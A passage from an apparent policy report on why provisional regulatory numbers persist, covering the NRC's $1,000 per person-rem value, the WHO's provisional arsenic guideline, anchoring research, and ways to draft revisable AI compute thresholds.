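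American consumer prices rose about 2.8-fold between 1975 and 1995, so the $1,000 would have had to rise to about $2,800 to keep its purchasing power. It stayed at $1,000, which by 1995 was worth about $350 in 1975 dollars. Inflation had therefore cut the real price of a person-rem by nearly two thirds, although no one had decided that radiation mattered less.

The NRC revised the value in its 1995 review, NUREG-1530, and again in a 2022 edition. Both times it multiplied the value of a statistical life (what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death) by the estimated health risk from one person-rem.

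| Year | Value per person-rem | How the NRC reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | Interim choice, with no formula |
| 1995 | $2,000 | $3 million × 0.0007 = $2,100, rounded to the nearest thousand |
| 2022 | $5,200, in 2014 dollars | $9 million × 0.00058 = $5,220, rounded to two significant figures |

The first revision therefore doubled the number but left it about 30 per cent below the original in real terms. At the same time, the NRC told analysts to start discounting future benefits by 7 per cent a year, which offset much of the increase. Averting one person-rem a year for 20 years had been worth $20,000 (20 × $1,000). At $2,000 with discounting, it was worth $21,200. The NRC acknowledged that the two changes cancelled out for most purposes, except for severe accidents, where analysts now had to add property damage separately.

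In its 1995 review, the NRC promised to revisit the new value periodically and adjust it whenever the underlying figures moved the rounded result by $1,000 or more. General inflation alone would have pushed the underlying $2,100 past $2,500 by about 2003, raising the rounded value to $3,000. The staff started new research only in 2009, and the revision took until February 2022. It included a method for keeping the figure up to date, which the 1995 version had lacked.

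### The interim value after 51 years

Neither revision changed the regulation, so the NRC has had two official prices for the same dose since 1995. That year it wrote that it would consider deleting the remaining references to $1,000, and it proposed using $2,000 for routine releases too. But the 2022 edition confirms that applicants designing waste systems must still use $1,000 instead of the newer value.

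The NRC treated the old $1,000 figure as binding until someone amended the regulation, even though the text keeps that figure only until the "adoption of better values". The agency had adopted a better value for its other analyses in 1995, so one could argue that the interim measure had already ended by its own terms.

In January 2022 the Commission ordered its staff to do so. The resulting draft, the NRC's *Cost-Benefit Analysis for Power Reactor Radwaste Systems*, would have replaced $1,000 with $5,200 and required applicants to adjust the new figure for inflation and income growth. It never became a rule. On 30 June 2026, Martin (2026) told the staff in *Staff Requirements* that the Commission had approved withdrawing the paper that contained the draft, because other rulemakings ordered by President Trump in 2025 were likely to affect the same rule.

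Two weeks later the NRC published the most relevant of them, a broad revision of its radiation standards. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it would be the most significant since 1991. It would remove the principle that exposures should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which Appendix I was written to put into numbers. The NRC proposes to retitle the appendix and add an alternative way to comply, based on a dose of no more than 25 millirem a year to a member of the public, but to leave the $1,000 paragraph unchanged. If the Commission adopts the proposal as written, applicants who choose the alternative could avoid the interim value, but it would still apply to everyone else. The NRC also plans to issue guidance telling companies that $5,200 is a reasonable value for other decisions about dose.

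McDermott (2026) reported in July, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, that the agency expected to finish the rules in the coming months. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, last checked on 26 August, still contained the $1,000 figure and the words "interim measure".

The delay may have done little harm. In 1995 the NRC reported that the value had hardly affected the design of waste systems, because the next available improvement usually cost far more than the threshold. The staff thought only an increase of at least tenfold would justify reopening past decisions, and $5,200 is well short of that. The agency's guide for these calculations lists equipment costs in 1975 dollars, so an applicant who uses its tables compares old prices with an old value, and inflation partly cancels out. The figure probably lasted in part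 because few people stood to gain from the formal rulemaking needed to correct it.

### What "provisional" meant for arsenic

Arsenic occurs naturally in groundwater in many countries, and people who drink it for years are more likely to develop cancers of the skin, bladder and lung. The WHO had recommended a maximum of 50 micrograms per litre since 1963. In the 1993 edition of its drinking-water guidelines, it reduced this to 10 and called the new value provisional.

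For substances that cause cancer, the WHO normally chose the concentration at which a lifetime of drinking the water would cause about one extra case per 100,000 people. For arsenic and skin cancer, it estimated that concentration at about 0.17 micrograms per litre. At 10 micrograms, the estimated risk was about 60 extra cases per 100,000. But ordinary laboratories could not reliably measure 0.17 micrograms, and waterworks could not remove enough arsenic to reach it.

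The WHO's "provisional" thus meant something different from "interim" in the nuclear regulation. The American commissioners did not know the right price for a person-rem, and theirs could have been too high or too low. The WHO had reason to think 10 was too high for health, but chose it because of the limits of measurement and treatment. The number should have come down as those limits eased.

More than thirty years later the guideline is still 10 and still provisional. Recent editions give the same practical reasons and urge suppliers to go lower where they have the resources.

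### How the EU and the United States adopted 10

The European Union cut its arsenic limit from 50 to 10 in its 1998 drinking-water directive and gave member states until the end of 2003 to comply. It based most of the directive's chemical limits on WHO guidelines, so the new limit probably came from the WHO's arsenic guideline. The directive lists 10 as a legal limit, without the word "provisional", and the EU kept it when it rewrote the directive in 2020.

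The United States took longer. Its limit of 50 micrograms per litre dated from 1942, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept it in its national "interim" drinking-water regulations in 1975, the same year as the nuclear figure. The interim limit was still in force in 1996, when Congress gave the EPA a deadline for a new one. In June 2000 the agency proposed 5 micrograms per litre and asked for comments on 3, 10 and 20. It compared all four in its final rule of January 2001.

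| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Estimated annual cost | Estimated annual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $698 million | $214–491 million |
| 5 | $415 million | $191–356 million |
| 10 | $180 million | $140–198 million |
| 20 | $67 million | $66–75 million |

The benefits are mainly the value of avoided bladder and lung cancers. The costs assume a discount rate of 3 per cent. The differences between the rows are more informative than the totals. Tightening the limit from 20 to 10 would cost another $113 million a year and bring roughly $74 million to $123 million in benefits, so the benefits could just cover the cost. Going from 10 to 5 would cost $235 million more for an extra $51 million to $158 million in benefits. The EPA considered a limit of 3 feasible and thought laboratories could measure it reliably, but chose 10 because the benefits of a stricter limit did not justify its costs.

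This is fairly good evidence that the United States did not just copy the WHO. An agency that wanted to match the guideline would probably not have proposed 5 first. The EPA also settled on 10 because of cost, while the WHO's reasons included measurement limits that the EPA no longer considered a problem. But the EPA's choice was only partly independent. Although 10 did better than three alternatives in its calculation, 10 was probably among the options because the WHO and the EU already used it. The EPA did not publish the same comparison for 8 or 12, either of which might have done better. It also left out benefits it could not put a price on, such as fewer deaths from other diseases linked to arsenic, and counting them would favour a lower limit.

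In 2001 the new Bush administration suspended the arsenic rule and asked for outside reviews. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the cancer risks were higher than the EPA had estimated. That October the EPA still kept the limit at 10 parts per billion, and water systems had to comply from January 2006.

### Countries above and below the guideline

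Bangladesh, where millions of people rely on contaminated wells, kept the limit of 50 micrograms per litre that the WHO had recommended until 1993. In a national testing campaign in the early 2000s, workers painted wells red if they were above 50 and green if they were below it. A well at 40 was painted green, although its water had four times the WHO's newer guideline value of 10. A lower threshold would have marked many more wells as unsafe in places with few alternatives, and the field kits of the time were unreliable near 10. Pakistan's 2010 standards also used 50.

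Other jurisdictions set stricter limits. New Jersey has enforced a limit of 5 since 2006, Denmark adopted the same limit in 2017, and New Hampshire did in 2021. Dutch water companies have set themselves a target of 1. Australia, however, raised its recommended limit from 7 in its 1996 guidelines to 10 in the 2011 edition, perhaps because of the international figure.

### What the labels achieved

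By labelling the nuclear figure of $1,000 provisional, the Commission acknowledged that it had no good basis for it, and later staff could quote the label when they argued for a change. But staff still used the figure for accidents and property damage, and the label made no one responsible for finding the "better values". When the NRC did find them, the old value stayed in the regulation despite the label.

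The arsenic label was more useful because the WHO explained why it had not set a lower number. A government with good laboratories and enough money could tell that 10 micrograms per litre was not a safe level and that it had reason to set a lower limit. Some did, though their own health and cost assessments may have mattered more than the word "provisional". The label did not bind governments that kept 50, and the EU dropped it when it turned the guideline into law.

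We can't tell from either case what would have happened without the provisional label. The $1,000 figure might have spread even faster, or fewer places might have set arsenic limits below 10. But both numbers stayed in use for decades while still labelled provisional in the original documents, so the label alone was not enough to get either one replaced.

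## Why people reuse a number: anchoring experiments and other explanations

A label such as "interim" should discourage reuse if people reuse a number because they mistake it for a settled one. It should help much less if a number can influence even people who know it is meaningless. Psychologists have found such influence in anchoring experiments since the 1970s, but it usually moves people only part of the way towards the number. Lawmakers and auditors tend to reuse a figure exactly, which copying and the wish to match other people's rules explain better than anchoring does.

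### The main experiments

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, and participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower before giving their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group given 10 and 45 per cent in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

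A common measure of its strength is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = difference between the groups' estimates ÷ difference between the numbers they saw

For the wheel, the index is 20 ÷ 55, or 36 per cent. An index of zero would mean that the numbers made no difference to the estimates, and an index of 100 per cent would mean that the estimates moved as far apart as the numbers.

Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested anchoring in a setting closer to professional work. They took estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, to a house for sale and gave them a packet of information about it, varying the listing price between groups. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at about $114,200 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at about $128,800. Few of them named the listing price among their main considerations. Being influenced by it may not have been a mistake, though, since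 a seller usually has some reason for the asking price. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports an anchoring index of 67 per cent for agents.

German researchers tested legal professionals with numbers that carried less information. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read a case file. In the file, a computer science student playing the prosecutor demanded a prison sentence. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months.

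*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) is the best-known of these studies, and Englich (2006) gives the details in *Blind or Biased?* The invented case concerned a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors read that the prosecution wanted either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the figure was random. In another, junior lawyers determined the demand themselves by rolling dice loaded to give three or nine, and wrote it on their questionnaires. Although 79 per cent of the junior lawyers called the demand irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled nine gave sentences averaging about 7.8 months, and those who rolled three about 5.3.

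| What participants judged | Low and high numbers shown | Typical answers | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 36% |
| Value of a house (estate agents) | $119,900 and $149,900 | $114,200 and $128,800 | 49% |
| Prison sentence (judges) | 12 and 34 months | Almost 8 months apart | About 35% |
| Shoplifting sentence (junior lawyers) | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 42% |

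On this evidence, an official who has seen the 10^26 compute line should choose a figure closer to 10^26 than they otherwise would, but not necessarily 10^26 itself. Rounding could then produce an exact match, but only if the official's own estimate was already fairly close. Suppose their best guess is 2 × 10^25 and they round to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale. Without an anchor they would write 10^25. If seeing 10^26 moves them 40 per cent of the way there on the same scale, their estimate becomes about 3.8 × 10^25, which rounds to 10^26. An official whose guess was 10^24 would move to about 6 × 10^24 and round to 10^25.

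### How well the results hold up

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. They told participants as a fact that Chicago's population was more than 200,000 or less than 5 million, a slight change from the earlier procedure, which asked whether it was above or below a given number. The first group's average estimate was 1.03 million and the second's was 3 million, a difference equal to 41 per cent of the difference between the two anchors. For the distance from San Francisco to New York, which Americans know better, the figure was only 25 per cent.

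*Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* describes these effects as stronger than those in the original study. That is true of the standardised effect, which is the difference between groups divided by the spread of the answers. The raw differences were smaller, according to a comparison of the two datasets in the blog post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*. The post also argues that people may treat the number as a hint. Someone with little idea of Chicago's size has good reason to assume that an experimenter who mentions 5 million chose the figure because it is relevant.

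Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects measured in earlier studies. The average effect was about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. It remained large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. But the effect was smaller or absent when the numbers people saw were random, when the numbers were for a different quantity from the one being estimated, or when people saw them without having to compare them with anything.

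Random numbers have had mixed effects in experiments on what people would pay or accept for goods. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers. Students with higher digits then offered much more. A Swedish replication found a similar effect, but two later experiments in which participants saw dice determine the number found none, possibly because dice make it obvious that a number is random, while people may suspect that an experimenter has a reason for asking for their social security number.

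The German lawyers also saw dice determine their number, so visible randomness can't be the whole explanation. But they wrote the result down as a prosecutor's demand and judged whether it was too high or too low, which may have given it a meaning that a dice roll alone lacks. A failed replication can also be inconclusive. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, examined one that found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original. The replication's data were too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as 0.64.

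*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 8,549 participants, is the best summary of the evidence on legal decisions. In studies that compared a high number with a low one, the average difference was 0.91 standard deviations, or 0.62 after a correction for publication bias. In studies that compared one number with none, it was 0.58, or 0.40 after the correction. The dice experiment found an effect of 0.80, but it had only 52 participants, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. If it were 0.62, the two groups' sentences would differ by about two months instead of two and a half.

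Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. Under a rival theory, people first consider whether the number might be right, which brings supporting facts to mind. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested the first theory, which predicts that hurrying people should strengthen the effect. In four experiments with 898 people, it did not. Anchoring appeared in the two experiments where participants typed in an estimate, was inconsistent in one that used a visual scale, and was absent in one that offered a choice between two options. An official who has to write a figure into a blank space is doing something closer to typing in an estimate.

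### Experts, warnings and precise figures

Expertise gives limited protection against anchoring. Bystranowski and colleagues found slightly smaller effects among legal professionals than among lay people, but the difference could have been due to chance. Englich reports that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and more certain of their decisions. However, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that participants who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected by the anchor.

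The strength of anchoring may depend on how much anyone can know about the quantity. Across 11 preregistered experiments, *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* found more anchoring where people's judgements were less precise. A card-payment specialist knows a good deal about software flaws, but nobody knows at what level of training compute a model becomes dangerous, so even the best-informed official has little basis for judging a published figure.

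Telling people to ignore the number does little to reduce anchoring. Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that a warning did not reduce it, and some of Röseler's group reported the same in 2022. More active measures seem to work better. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer mentioned a price to car experts before asking them to value a used car. The price had less effect on experts who first had to give arguments against it. Both *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and the experiment with 1,968 people also found weaker effects when researchers used a method to counter the bias.

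The evidence on precise figures is mixed. In negotiation experiments, an opening offer of €121.63 had more influence than one of €125, and €125 had more than a round €120, perhaps because a precise figure looks as though someone has calculated it. Later work found that too much precision weakens the effect on experts, and in the experiment with 1,968 people, precision made little or no difference. The figures that spread in AI law, card security and health economics were nearly all round, so a number doesn't have to be precise to spread. That doesn't refute the negotiation research, since few authors offered a precise figure that anyone could have copied.

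Caps on damages are the closest thing in these experiments to a regulatory threshold. Hinsz and Indahl found in 1995 that mock jurors awarded more when they knew of a cap, even though caps are meant to limit awards. Robbennolt and Studebaker found in 1999 that high caps on punitive damages made awards larger and more variable than having no cap. A maximum in an AI rule might similarly work as a suggestion.

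Participants in the legal experiments set damages and punishments, not regulatory thresholds, so applying the results to officials who write AI rules requires an inference. Some more direct evidence comes from estimates of AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that members of the public estimated a far lower chance of human extinction from AI when the question included examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The examples may have acted as anchors, but the switch to odds may have mattered as much.

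A comment on *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* gives an anecdote from a forecasting workshop, where about a dozen people estimated the probability of an event with internet access and time to reason it through. The organisers had printed a large number in the corner of half the sheets and a small one on the rest, and the groups' averages reportedly differed about tenfold. Another commenter points out that a large replication of a published experiment on incidental numbers like these found no effect, so the anecdote deserves little weight.

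### American sentencing after 2005

Federal judges in the United States have used sentencing guidelines since 1987. The guidelines recommend a range of months based on the offence and the defendant's record. Judges usually had to stay within that range until 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. The share of sentences within the range then fell substantially, from roughly 70 per cent to a little over half by 2012, but many judges evidently kept using the ranges even though they no longer had to.

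Judges had reasons other than anchoring to stay close to the range. They must still calculate it before sentencing, and an appeal court may presume that a sentence inside it is reasonable. Prosecutors and defence lawyers negotiate pleas with the range in mind. Some crimes carry mandatory minimum sentences, which *Booker* left in place. Many judges may also agree with the guidelines. As Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) explain in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, alarm about crack cocaine could lead legislators to recommend longer sentences and judges to impose them, even if no judge looked at the recommendation.

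Bushway and colleagues got round this problem by using clerical mistakes. Maryland's sentencing guidelines have always been advisory, and lawyers work out the recommended sentence by hand on a worksheet. About a tenth of the recommendations were wrong. The mistakes were unrelated to how severely anyone wanted to punish the defendant, so any effect they had on the sentence must have come from the worksheet.

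In drug cases, each month that a mistake added to the recommendation lengthened the sentence by about six days. When the recommendation was correct, each additional month went with about twelve more days in the sentence, so roughly half of that link was the direct influence of the number. Across the cases, a typical mistake that set the recommendation 18 months too low shortened the sentence by nearly eight months, while a typical mistake that set it 27 months too high added only about four. In property cases, which judges see often, Bushway and colleagues found no direct influence.

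This is good evidence that an advisory number can change decisions, but it does not show that anchoring is the reason. Both lawyers are expected to agree on the final worksheet, so a judge could reasonably assume the recommendation accurately reflected the guidelines. The lawyers may also have negotiated a plea based on the wrong figure before the judge saw it.

Judges also learn from one another. *When in Rome... on local norms and sentencing decisions* (Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues, 2019) found that judges in North Carolina, who rotate between courts, gradually adopt the sentencing habits of a new court. The slow pace suggests that they are learning what colleagues and local people expect, rather than anchoring on a number, which takes effect within minutes in experiments. Judges who have never met may also choose the same sentence, such as 12 months, because people favour certain numbers.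 Francis Galton noticed in 1895 that sentences cluster at certain whole numbers of months and years, as *Sentencing and Conventional Number Preferences* (2006) recounts.

### Matching what others use

Sometimes people reuse a number because the rules require it, as when a scanning company applies the card industry's 4.0 pass mark. Reuse needs further explanation, psychological or otherwise, only when someone could have picked another number.

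People may settle on a number because each expects the others to choose it. Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked a group of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers were better than the alternatives only because each person expected the other to think of them. Schelling thought that bargainers settle on round numbers for the same reason. For example, he suggested that a salesman who quotes $2,507.63 for a car invites the buyer to ask for $7.63 off.

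A threshold can also be a focal point. A legislator who adopts another state's definition avoids an argument about which figure is best, and developers have one fewer definition to follow. The spread of 10^26 through American state laws fits this explanation well.

Focal points work even if everyone knows the choice is arbitrary, just as drivers keep to one side of the road without believing it is the better side. If people reuse a number to coordinate, they should do so mainly when they gain from matching others. A company that sets a private trigger for its own internal tests gains little from matching anyone, so it should feel free to choose its own figure, but anchoring would affect it as much as it affects a legislator. If California moved to 10^25, other states trying to coordinate would have a reason to adopt exactly that figure at once, while officials anchored on the old number would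 gradually move only part of the way towards it.

### Copied text

Drafters often start from an existing document and change only what they have to. Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott studied an extreme case in *The 3½ Minute Transaction* (2013). Government bonds commonly contain a *pari passu* clause, a promise that the bonds will rank equally with the country's other debts. In 2000 a court in Brussels read such a clause to mean that Peru could not pay its other creditors without also paying a hedge fund that had refused to join a debt restructuring. Many lawyers considered the ruling wrong and dangerous. A few words in new bonds would have removed the danger, but for years most new bonds kept the old wording. When Gulati and Scott interviewed lawyers who worked on these bonds, many could not explain what the clause was for.

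The clause eventually changed because drafters had a new model to copy. In 2014, after American courts had interpreted a similar clause against Argentina, the International Capital Market Association published revised wording, and issuers soon used it in new bonds.

Anchoring requires someone to make an estimate, but a drafter can copy a clause, including its number, without making one. If the number was copied, the surrounding words and any mistakes should appear in the new text too, as the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" from Biden's order does in California's law. Asking drafters what threshold they would have chosen themselves could also help distinguish the two explanations. Anchored drafters should give a number close to the one in the text, while drafters who copied it may never have thought about it and could name almost anything.

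### A line that is easy to defend

An auditor who uses 0.8 as the passing threshold for a hiring tool can cite a federal guideline. Using 0.85 instead would mean having to justify the number, perhaps to a court, so the auditor would take on some risk for little reward even if 0.85 is the better figure.

If auditors use 0.8 because it is easy to defend, their official reports should cluster at that number, but their answers should vary when they are asked anonymously which ratio would worry them. Anchoring should pull the anonymous answers towards 0.8 as well. Defensibility also depends on the number's standing, so a figure from a government agency should spread further than the same figure from a blog, and auditors should drop a figure once a court rejects it. In Englich's account, by contrast, judges responded to numbers in a journalist's question and even in a spectator's shout.

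### Lost caveats

James March and Herbert Simon described a fourth process, uncertainty absorption, in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes it on without the evidence. The next person can't judge how uncertain the conclusion is and has to trust the sender. Without anyone lying or miscalculating, an analyst's "perhaps 10^26, give or take a factor of ten" can become "about 10^26" in a briefing and then "10^26" in a bill.

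Accounts of the dice experiment have lost a detail in the same way. Junior lawyers rolled the dice, but the abstract of *Playing dice with criminal sentences* describes its participants collectively as experienced legal professionals. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) describes the dice-rollers as German judges with more than 15 years on the bench, which fits the participants in the experiment with the computer science student. Readers who know only the book will think the evidence that dice rolls influence judges is stronger than it is.

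If people reuse a number mainly because its caveats were lost, those who learn it was a guess should use it less, or at least check it first. Reuse should also be most common among people furthest from the original source. Anchoring gives no reason to expect either pattern, because participants in anchoring experiments are often influenced by a number even when they know where it came from.

### Telling the explanations apart

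| Explanation | If drafters know the figure is arbitrary | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Some influence remains | New figures land near the old one, seldom exactly on it |
| Matching others | They still use it | Reuse depends on how many others use it |
| Copied text | They still use it unless someone edits the clause | Wording and mistakes travel with the figure |
| A defensible line | They still use it if it has official standing | Official choices match it, but private estimates vary |
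| Lost caveats | They use it less or check it first | Reuse increases with distance from the source |

Several causes can operate at once. A governor's staff might copy a clause because it is convenient, keep its threshold because other states have it, and defend it later because it is now the law.

Some people have reused figures while openly doubting them. Wright and colleagues were willing to see an arbitrary minimum ratio in hiring law, and NRC staff kept using $1,000 per person-rem even in documents that repeated its caveats. Lost caveats can't explain these cases. Anchoring doesn't explain them much better, because keeping an existing figure didn't require anyone to estimate anything. Convenience and the protection an official number gives are more likely reasons.

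An experiment could separate several of these causes. Researchers would give officials a draft AI rule with a randomly chosen compute threshold, 3 × 10^24 operations for some and 3 × 10^26 for others. Half of each group would learn that the figure was random, and half of those would also learn that a neighbouring state had adopted it. Every official would then write down a private estimate of the right threshold and, separately, the figure they would put in the law. If the private estimates moved towards the draft's number even among officials who knew it was random, that would be anchoring. If only the figures for the law moved, and mainly among officials who knew about the neighbouring state, the officials would be trying to match that state.

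## How to write a number so that it can still be changed

Whoever drafts a number decides what text accompanies it and who may change it later. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, explains why changes become necessary. Lawmakers often want to regulate something they can't measure, such as danger, so they write the rule about something they can, such as training compute. LawAI calls a rule misspecified when the measure no longer serves the rule's purpose. In 1992, for example, Congress made manufacturers of digital audio recorders pay royalties, expecting digital tape to become a household technology. The law's definitions left out recordings on computer hard drives, and it was obsolete within six years. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court held that the law did not apply, because the player copied its music from a hard drive.

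### Purpose and derivation

The easiest precaution is to state what the number is for. LawAI recommends stating this in the rule itself, partly so that officials don't start treating the measure as the goal. It concedes that there is little evidence on whether such purpose clauses work, though they have played a key role in some important court decisions.

A drafter can also publish the reasoning behind the number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the thresholds in a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22.

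The institute acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would take. Researchers can estimate from compute how well a model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do, and even then only if algorithms and data stay the same. The institute compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It therefore set the ban threshold well below the largest existing models, which it did not yet consider dangerous. It set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. It calls the figures its "current best guess" and explains them partly for negotiators who might one day change them.

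Readers can check reasoning of this kind. The institute estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and that the treaty might take one or two years to come into force. By then, a model trained with 10^24 operations would match one that took 3 to 9 × 10^24 when the institute was writing. DeepSeek's R1, which the institute puts at about 4 × 10^24 and describes as near the frontier, is inside that range. By these figures, the limit might permit new models as capable as R1, although the institute wanted to keep new models below the frontier. Biden's order gave no reasoning for its figure of 10^26, so readers could not check it in the same way.

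Publishing the reasoning behind a number also gives opponents something to attack, and documents that cite the number don't always include the reasoning. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, gives the figure 10^24 without explaining it.

### A range instead of one figure

In 2010 a group of US agencies published four estimates of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year: $5, $21, $35 and $65. They differed mainly in how heavily they discounted future damage. The group stressed the importance of considering the full range, but it also called $21 the "central" value, and that was the figure most people quoted. If one value in a range has a special name, readers will probably disregard the others.

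Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range around a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly, which may reassure drafters who worry that a range makes them look unsure. Their five experiments, published in 2020, involved 5,780 people, and one used a real article on the BBC News website.

A range is harder to use in a legal threshold, since a company has to know which side of the line it is on. One solution is to attach a different duty to each end. The draft treaty, for example, requires monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 and imposes a ban above that. A mistake in either figure then matters less than it would if a single line separated no duties from a ban.

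### Rating the evidence

Two numbers can look equally solid on the page when one comes from measurements and the other from a hunch. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, proposed a notation to show the difference in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). They called it NUSAP, after its five parts:

- numeral, the figure itself;
- unit, what it counts;
- spread, how far the true value might be from it;
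- assessment, an overall judgement of its reliability;
- pedigree, a rating of how people arrived at it.

Users of the scheme commonly rate pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. The table shows scores for two compute thresholds on four of them. The scores are illustrative, and another rater might differ by a point on some criteria.

| Criterion | 10^26 in American law | 10^23 in the EU guidelines |
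|---|---|---|
| How closely the quantity tracks what matters | 2: correlated with capability | 2: correlated with generality |
| Empirical basis | 1: an educated guess | 3: a small sample of models |
| Method | 0: none published | 2: published but open to dispute |
| Validation | 0: none | 0: none |
| Total out of 16 | 3 | 7 |

Dutch researchers used NUSAP in 2005 to examine the official estimate of solvent emissions from paint in the Netherlands. Such an exercise helps the people responsible for an estimate find the weak assumptions that affect it most. It takes expert time, and the ratings can also become hard to change. Ecoinvent's developers adapted the pedigree scores for their large database, which is used to calculate the environmental impact of products, and converted them into margins of error. For years the conversion factors were expert guesses, and when researchers later compared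 them with data, some did not match.

Evidence from medicine suggests that ratings alone won't stop people from basing firm rules on weak evidence. WHO guideline panels rate the strength of a recommendation and the quality of its evidence. In 2014 Paul Alexander and colleagues examined 289 recommendations that panels had rated strong, and found that 55 per cent relied on evidence the panels had rated low or very low. The ratings did make the mismatch much easier for Alexander's team to find.

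### Square brackets

Diplomats put square brackets around words or figures they have not agreed on. Three days before governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, the draft still contained three options for the temperature goal: below 2°C, well below 2°C with efforts towards 1.5°C, and below 1.5°C. The final text is close to the second option.

Brackets work better than a word like "interim" because negotiators have to remove them before adopting the text, so someone must decide on each figure. Bracketed figures also have no legal force. Anthropic worried that it had broken its own policy by replacing test tasks it had called placeholders. If the tasks had been in brackets, Anthropic could have replaced them freely, but it also would not have committed to running them.

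The protection ends when the text is adopted and the brackets are removed. Readers then lose the easiest way to see that the parties disagreed. Negotiators can also bracket a figure they don't object to so that they can trade it for something else later.

### Presumptions

A rebuttable presumption, like the one attached to the EU's 10^25 threshold, allows exceptions in cases where the threshold is wrong, without anyone having to amend the number. American merger law has used one for more than sixty years. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a merger that would have given one bank at least 30 per cent of its local market. The Court did not specify the smallest share that would threaten competition, but said that 30 per cent clearly did. Companies could still try to show that their merger was harmless, and in 1974 the Court accepted such a defence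 from a coal producer whose reserves were mostly committed under contract.

The presumption let courts take account of new facts, but 30 per cent still became a standard figure. In 1963 it was only the share in the case before the Court, and in 2023 the federal antitrust agencies made it a threshold in their merger guidelines.

Presumptions also correct errors mainly in one direction, because a company has a reason to contest the presumption when its model is above the threshold but won't volunteer that a model below it is dangerous. A drafter who worries about models the rule misses therefore has to let an official designate them too, as the EU did.

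### Other criteria, developers and the current frontier

If a law uses two criteria, the drafter has to choose between "and" and "or". California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that passed both a compute test and a cost test. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that passing either should be enough, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, generating training text with a model takes a lot of compute, which developers can avoid by paying more for text written by people. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on a model, mostly on human-written data, and trains it with 5 × 10^25 operations. The model would have passed only SB 1047's cost test, so the bill would have covered it only if it had used "or". The drawback of "or" is that the law covers more models that pose little risk.

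A law can also apply to companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, suggesting a company's spending on AI research as one possible test. A spending test would cover a leading developer even if it trained its models efficiently enough to stay below 10^26, as Anthropic apparently did, but it would miss a small company with one dangerous model. LawAI suggested that California handle hard cases through carve-outs, lighter duties for some companies and a process for granting exemptions. It reasoned that people who argue about a threshold often want to protect a particular group, such as start-ups, and that exempting that group may settle the argument without changing the threshold.

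A framework can also tie the number to the largest model of the day. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at about a third of the largest training run would cover roughly seven new models a year, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 21 or 22. Both counts stay fairly stable from year to year, though the margins of error are wide. But one company's decision then changes every other company's duties. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run and that run takes 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 is covered. If a competitor then trains a model with 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27 and the smaller model is no longer covered, although it is just as dangerous as before.

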